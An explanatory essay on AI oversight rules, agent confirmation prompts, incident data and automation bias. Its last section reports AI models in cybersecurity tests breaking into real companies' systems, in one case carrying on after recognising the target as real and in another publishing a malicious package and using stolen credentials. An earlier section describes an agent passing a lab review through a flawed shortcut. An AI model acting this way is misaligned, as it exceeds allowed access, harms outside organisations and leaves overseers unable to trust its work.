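Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire money or computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added others for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. The September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation.

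| Version | Mass harm | Autonomy or AI research | Earlier category, since dropped or downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | General autonomy, persuasion |
| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Automated AI research, undermining human control | Self-replication |
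| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated research, sabotage | Self-replication |

The companies have shifted the focus of their rules from autonomy in general towards automated research, probably because automated research could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare for it.

These thresholds measure what a model can do, not how much it does without approval, so none of them is an autonomy rule in the ordinary sense. A model that could run a laboratory's research would cross the threshold even if it waited for approval before every command. When a model crosses one, the company mainly tests it more, protects it better against theft, adds filters against misuse and has senior staff decide whether to release it. This is prior review, and nobody has to approve the model's individual actions afterwards.

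The frameworks also leave out most harm to bystanders. If an agent caused 50 deaths or got a stranger fired, the result would fall far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm. Protection in those cases depends on the usage policies and on the agent's own behaviour.

### When an agent has to ask

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and fill in forms. It asks for permission before consequential actions such as purchases, requires the user to watch during some sensitive tasks such as sending email, and refuses others, such as bank transfers. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude, released for testing that August, asks before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. In December 2025 Google described similar checks for its Chrome agent, which asks before it pays, sends a message, signs in with a saved password or opens a sensitive site such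 as a bank's. Coding agents commonly ask before running commands that could change or delete files, though users can relax this requirement.

| Action | Harm to the user | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Making a payment** | Lost money | Usually little |
| **Signing in** | A stolen or misused account | Little, unless the account holds other people's data |
| **Deleting files** | Lost work | Serious if colleagues or customers share the files |
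| **Sharing personal data** | Lost privacy | Equally serious if the data is about someone else |
| **Sending a message** | Embarrassment | Falls on the recipient and anyone the message mentions |
| **Publishing a post** | Damaged reputation | Falls on anyone the post is about |

The agent asks the user to confirm in every case, even when someone else would be harmed. This works well for payments, since the user would lose the money and probably knows what they meant to buy. It works less well for a message that falsely accuses a colleague of theft, because the user may believe the accusation or want to send it anyway, and the colleague won't see the confirmation request.

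A rule based on risk to bystanders would add other reasons for an agent to check with the user. The agent could ask again before it writes to 500 people instead of five, or before it contacts someone's employer. It could also delay an approved message for ten minutes so the user has time to notice a mistake.

In its rules for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also forbids automated decisions "in sensitive domains without human involvement", including law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Users are responsible for following this rule but may never read it, whereas a confirmation box doesn't depend on anyone having read the rules.

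An agent also has to recognise when to ask for confirmation. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT agent, asked in 92% of the test cases where it should have. Users can't catch errors in actions that the agent doesn't ask about, so if they caught 80% of the errors they were shown, they would catch about 74% overall, assuming that errors were equally common in the cases where the agent didn't ask. Newer agents may well do better.

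### How Claude should weigh harm to others

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 sets out the values the company tries to train into Claude. It lists considerations for Claude to weigh before helping with something potentially harmful, including the probability, severity and reversibility of the harm, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. If a legal activity would endanger only the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards respecting that person's choice.

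Consent matters much less when the danger is to somebody else. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. This is close to the narrow version of the bystander rule. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, even though it doesn't represent them.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others. If that one person would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm would be one death for every 100 answers. Answering a request that could cause at most a minor nuisance might be acceptable even if most senders had bad intentions.

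Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, during the current period of AI development, to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even above its broader ethical judgement. This priority holds whether or not a task endangers anyone. The constitution also advises Claude to take special care before destructive actions when it works autonomously, because mistakes can spread further and a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. What Claude should help with therefore depends on harm, while both harm and autonomy affect when it should stop and ask.

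This could protect a bystander whom the user has forgotten or doesn't care about. But the protection depends on the model's judgement, so it can't replace a human check on that judgement.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for the company's own models, puts more weight on human control. Microsoft published it on 14 September 2026, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If an agent could get a customer's refund only by using a login without permission, it would have to give up and report that it had failed.

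Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft's models may not expand their goals beyond what the operator requested or resist shutdown by authorised people. Any agents they delegate work to must follow at least the same limits. These rules fit the aims Microsoft AI described earlier in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which rejected an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

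Microsoft's draft protects outsiders through red lines that no customer can override, such as bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. For harms these red lines don't cover, the operator's control protects bystanders only if the operator wants to avoid the harm. For example, a company could tell its agent to cancel all its orders with a small supplier overnight. The supplier might go bankrupt even if the agent followed instructions, stayed within its limits and was easy to stop. Microsoft held a six-week consultation on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

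### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it pressed the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The surveillance limit depends on who is affected. It would apply even if an analyst approved every search, because the people being watched would still not have consented. The weapons limit depends instead on autonomy, so it would rule out a weapon that chose its own targets, even in an empty desert, but allow the strike-target software if an officer really made the decisions.

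Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits in a statement on 26 February. He argued that existing AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He therefore objected to full autonomy because of its risks, and that objection would weaken as the technology improved.

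Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent that.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It mainly objected to a private company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander shouldn't have to wonder during an attack whether a vendor will approve. But a supplier is also entitled to refuse a use that it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon could have bought another model. If the Pentagon didn't want either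 of the forbidden uses, the limits would have done it little harm beyond setting a precedent.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security on 27 February. The government normally reserves such measures for companies linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

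Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law. The two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first designation. The agreement allows OpenAI's models to be used for any lawful purpose, but they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so this restriction forbids much less than Anthropic's limit. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, which would prevent a later, looser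 directive from weakening the restriction. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, which makes them harder to install in a weapon, and that it would use its own safeguards and involve cleared staff.

Critics thought the surveillance terms were too weak. In early March OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in November require national security customers to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force". They also require the company's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use.

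Anthropic's public policy is stricter than the limits it defended against the Pentagon. It bans software for targeting or fire control, so an ordinary customer could not build the strike-target software on Claude even if an officer approved every strike. But Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so civilians near a target depend on contract terms they will probably never see.

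### Who can change the rules

The main objection to all these documents is that the companies write them, interpret them and can change them. OpenAI's list of changes to its usage policies has 14 entries since February 2021. In October 2022, the company stopped requiring developers to get approval before releasing an application. In an entry for January 2024, OpenAI describes the new text as clearer and more specific to each service, but doesn't mention that the same update removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses.

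Other companies have loosened their rules. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic's February 2026 framework weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

AI companies often cite competition as the reason for adjusting their own rules. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

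The companies answer that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Anthropic says it revises its usage policy as it learns how people use its models. OpenAI has said that before lowering a requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic defended its weaker promise to pause by arguing that the world could become less safe if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued.

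This is a good reason to let companies revise the details of their rules, and some revisions have helped the people affected. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy closed its business-to-business exemption, and OpenAI brought back prior approval for national security uses. But this reason does little to justify letting a company judge whether it has kept its own promises, especially when keeping them would delay a product.

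Enforcement is also difficult. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, and Anthropic can warn, limit or cut off customers. Such monitoring can detect a request for malware, but it can't easily show whether a recruiter read a CV before rejecting it, because that happens outside the model. The applicant might suspect that nobody read it, but has no contract with the AI company and may not know which model the employer used.

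The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that a company will sometimes keep a rule when that is expensive. Anthropic gave up government business and risked losing other customers to keep two restrictions. But those restrictions applied only to Claude, and the Pentagon had an agreement with a competitor by the end of the same day.

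## Whether human approval protects the people at risk

An employer can satisfy an AI company's usage policy by having a recruiter review the software's recommendations, even if nobody checks how many bad ones the recruiter stops. The autonomy rule and the bystander rule share a weakness because both assume that human involvement prevents harm. The autonomy rule usually also assumes that harm becomes more likely as systems act with less human direction. Incident records and experiments on reviewers provide some evidence on whether these assumptions are true.

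### Who gets hurt

Most recorded incidents involving generative AI harmed people or organisations that weren't using it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from two public databases and recorded up to two harmed groups for each. In 198 of them (40%), someone used the AI maliciously, for example to impersonate a company executive or to make pornographic images of a person without their knowledge. User approval can't protect the victims in those cases because the user is the attacker.

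The people harmed may differ for other kinds of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI in general, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a more even distribution in 962 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Members of the public suffered harm in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some incidents counted in more than one category. "The public" here means people harmed during ordinary activities they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border, so the term is close to "bystander", though job applicants have a separate category.

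These percentages depend a good deal on how the researchers defined their categories. For example, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed. But outsiders make up a large share of the victims in both their data and that of Richards and colleagues, so a rule that protected only users would leave many victims unprotected.

### Whether harm follows autonomy

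Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected a much larger set of 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each incident using a written codebook and had to quote evidence for every label. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

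The codebook includes a question about who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The possible answers are nobody, a human on the loop, a human in the loop, a person who acted using the system as a tool, and "unknown". The person harmed never counts as the reviewer. A company that automatically suspends every account above some risk score has nobody in the loop, because no one looks at individual cases.

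The published results compare incidents by type of risk, by who suffered and by where the harm arose, but not by these levels of autonomy. The released dataset includes the labels, so other researchers could count the incidents at each level, but the counts wouldn't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely. That would also require knowing how many systems operate at each level and how many decisions they make, which nobody knows. Suppose 60% of incidents involved systems without a reviewer. If 90% of all systems ran without one, the reviewed systems would be six times as likely to appear in the database. If only 10% did, the unreviewed systems would be 13.5 times as likely to appear.

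Much of the harm in the data required no autonomy. Malicious use and other misuse make up 43% of the 9,001 incidents. In many of these, someone used AI as a tool to make a deepfake or run a scam, which fits the codebook's lowest level of autonomy. The autonomy rule would require little oversight of such tools, although most of their victims never used them.

### What the records leave out

All three databases rely heavily on the press. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, that almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, and that a handful of people submitted hundreds of them. The database will probably include a deepfake of a famous actor but miss a thousand job applicants whom software wrongly ranked below the cut-off, because the applicants have no idea that it happened. Harm that builds up slowly is probably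 missing too, since the databases mostly record single events.

A more serious problem for judging human approval is that an error caught in time seldom becomes an incident. If reviewers stopped 90 of 100 dangerous errors, a database could contain only the ten they missed, and the reviewers would look useless. Some high-risk industries collect reports of near misses for this reason. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI. They also note that the European Commission's reporting template focuses narrowly on users in its questions about who was affected, so official reports may not count bystanders properly either.

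Company filings do little to fill these gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, then checked whether the company had mentioned the relevant type before the incident or in its next filing.

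| Who suffered the harm | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| **Individuals or organisations** | 41% |
| **Groups of people** | 53% |
| **Society** | 78% |

This pattern fits the incentive argument for protecting outsiders. A customer or an injured driver can sue, but it is hard to claim damages for a general loss of trust in the news. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The figures don't separate users from bystanders, though, since an "individual" could be either the driver or the pedestrian. An omission also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because the filings exist to inform investors. Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents with an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although harms such as disinformation remained almost entirely absent from the filings.

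### How many errors reviewers miss

Incident records can't show how often human reviewers catch errors, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't provide the protection the policies expect. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency may buy a flawed tool because an official will check its output, and when the official misses an error, the vendor and the policymakers escape much of the blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

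Part of the explanation is automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid gave no alert for an event that the instruments showed, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, while students with no aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

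Experts also over-rely on automated suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
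| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced** | 82% | About 45% |

The last column shows roughly how often each group caught the software's errors. Radiologists also make mistakes without the software, so its suggestions may not explain the whole drop. But a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right would find the three groups almost identical, and could assign the reviewing to people who would miss four out of five errors.

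For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI in national security, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make some reviewers worse, though the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't test the effect of a course.

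The general public may also be a poor guide to how officers behave. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from the US Military Academy and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging for the strike-target software, but an experiment can't easily reproduce a commander's exhaustion or a long queue of targets. The paper also warns that the dangers of military AI come from senior commanders' decisions about how to organise the work as well as from individual bias.

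### Supervising agents

An agent's supervisor has to judge a long sequence of actions as well as the final result. In the main experiment for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken, and sometimes contained a silent defect that was easy to overlook. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, actions and confidence. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it, yet a checklist audit would have passed many of these reviews.

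Better displays don't necessarily help people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface showed them the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have counted the new interface as a success.

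Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, show how a wrong procedure can get past a reviewer. They observed a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on ordinary lab work. One task was to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have found each fly's average speed and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work. With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

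Checking AI agents' work takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Few users would spend that long checking an answer they could have looked up.

Professional developers don't seem to do much of this reading either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Most found supervision demanding even when the agent had reduced their workload. The paper hypothesizes that tiring supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, and leaves this for others to test.

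Supervisors might also become worse at the job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", and that people lose the skills they need to check work when a machine does it. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but there is some evidence of lost skill in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

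### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human on the loop, a safety driver who sat at the wheel to watch the road and could take over and stop the car if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, only 0.2 seconds before the collision. At about 40 miles an hour, it travelled less than four metres between the alert and the impact.

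The driver of the Uber test car had been streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the human check could have worked. But Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and did little to check whether drivers were paying attention. Whenever its own software was driving, Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which didn't need the driver's attention, and relied on the driver instead. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

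The driver's presence did not protect Herzberg, but it determined who took the blame. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

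### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

The best available figures suggest that driverless taxis, which have no safety driver, injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo's driving in four American cities up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

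The researchers worked for Waymo. Much of their crash data is public, because the federal road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the researchers chose how to estimate the human crash rate. They had to adjust that estimate for minor crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjustment would have to overstate the human rate by a factor of about 12 to eliminate the difference for pedestrians. The results are harder to apply to other companies, or to snow and fast rural roads.

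An average can also hide a particular kind of failure. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its taxis had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, where the school district had recorded the violations on bus cameras. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A driver aboard would probably have realised someone was under the car. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, as Allmendinger and colleagues note.

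The Uber and Waymo cases show that a more autonomous car can be less dangerous to bystanders than a less autonomous one. The autonomy rule would still have required more human involvement for the Waymo car. The cases don't show that removing the driver made cars safer, because Waymo's software was years newer and much better tested, and a single death is weak evidence of Uber's average risk.

### The school in Minab

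The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir disputes the claim about AI, saying there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

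The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders don't know what the software recommended, who approved the target, how long they spent on it or whether they saw the warnings. It is too early to attribute the deaths in Minab to AI, or to conclude that the software wasn't to blame because a person approved the target.

If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, even a careful approval could have failed. An officer who checked the target against the same old records would have found no discrepancy. Only a newer source, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the town, could have revealed that children were there.

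The pace may have mattered too. If checking a target properly took ten minutes, checking 1,000 would take 167 hours, or about a full day for seven officers working around the clock. The military has far more than seven officers, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. Investigators still have good reason to ask how many people did the checking, though the number of strikes doesn't prove that the checks were hasty.

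### When reviewers do catch errors

Human reviewers sometimes catch software errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use software that scores each child's risk to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They overrode wrong scores even when this required a supervisor's approval.

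Besides the score, the staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so a wrong score could seem out of place. The radiologists also had independent evidence in the scans, but scans are difficult to read, and a confident suggestion can influence the reading. Independent evidence probably helps most when it is easy to interpret.

Whether human approval helps also depends on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

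Reviewers can make results worse by rejecting correct outputs. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches eight of them but overturns 2% of the 990 correct decisions will leave two errors and add about 20 new ones. Catching most errors is therefore not enough if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The two are usually not equally harmful when choosing strike targets, since wrongly sparing a warehouse endangers far fewer civilians than wrongly bombing a school. In medical diagnoses or benefit payments, a needless override can hurt someone as badly as a missed error.

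Htin suggests that judges should record their own reasoning before they see a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. Experimental evidence supports this kind of delay. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs on 199 people, including one that made them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. Such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its suggestion did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

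Explanations and practice alone may not be enough. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article proposed that the AI Act require randomised trials of oversight for each high-risk use, and keep a biased system off the market if people couldn't correct it. Htin recommends training people on the ways a system fails as well as on its normal operation. That seems more promising than general lessons about AI, because a reviewer who has seen a particular failure at least knows what it looks like.

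A well-chosen check can also save a reviewer from reading everything. In the fruit-fly laboratory, the lead researcher used a simple graph to check an analysis of how a fly walks. A fly alternates its left and right front legs as it walks, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, a person can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. But Passi and Singh add that if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the graph could still look right. A quick check can therefore miss some kinds of error, and choosing a good one requires knowing the subject well.

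Most of these conditions depend on the organisation more than on the reviewer. Passi and Singh say that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also say users should be able to know what a system can do, observe what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A stop button only lets users intervene, and it is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. It wouldn't have helped the owners of outside systems that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026, because they had no access to it.

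People with the authority to override software need some protection when they do so. According to Htin, social workers who use predictive software will face blame for ignoring the data if they override it and a child dies, and for the result if they follow it and it discriminates. An agency that investigates only the overrides that end badly will teach its staff to approve whatever the software recommends.

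## Setting oversight for AI agents

Someone who deploys an AI agent may not know what it will do or whom it could harm, whereas a hospital that buys dosing software knows both. The same agent might suggest sentences for its user to accept or delete one day, then book flights, write to a supplier and change a database without asking anyone the next. A single autonomy score would be wrong for at least one of those days, because the agent's autonomy changes even though its code doesn't. Under a rule based on risk to bystanders, nobody can list in advance the people an agent could harm, because they depend on which websites it opens and whom it contacts.

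Autonomy also changes as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code, the company's coding agent, act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They relied less on approving each action and more on watching for trouble. Claude Code requires approval of every action by default, so an inspector who graded it by its default settings would misjudge how much autonomy many experienced users give it.

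### How people use agents

For the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, that customers' agents made through its developer interface. Claude read each one in context and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

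| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing medical records to users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending reminders to people due at a meeting | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a computer system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

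These groups come from the extremes, so they can't show how closely the two scores correlate overall. Across the whole sample, the vast majority of actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied much more widely. Few groups scored high on both. An oversight rule based only on autonomy would therefore direct much of the scrutiny to harmless work, such as the system checks, and little to the chemicals. The last group may be less dangerous than it looks, because Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

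The scores are a model's rough judgements, useful mainly for comparing actions. They also don't separate harm to the user, such as losing money on a trade they requested, from harm to outsiders, such as a patient whose medical record is leaked.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73%, which doesn't mean that a human approved each action. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

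Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The published percentages don't show how many of these actions a person checked. Since 27% of all tool calls apparently had no human involved, anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 could have gone unchecked. The 0.8% may also rise as agents spread to other work, because nearly half the sample was software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it.

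Anthropic argues against laws that require approval of every action. It says such laws would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on tired reviewers also supports it. The argument is weakest for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because a user who notices a mistake ten seconds later is too late to stop it.

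### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, was involved in all three companies' tests. Anthropic's and Google's models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find hidden information.

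Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and staff found a fourth in August. In its prompts, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access but hadn't told them which systems were off limits. A configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
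|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| **Mythos 5** | Published a malicious package in a public software store, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
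| **Internal research model** | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| **Early version of Opus 4.6** | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, saying the models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that explanation and instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in its attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

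Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company and the model had internet access by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

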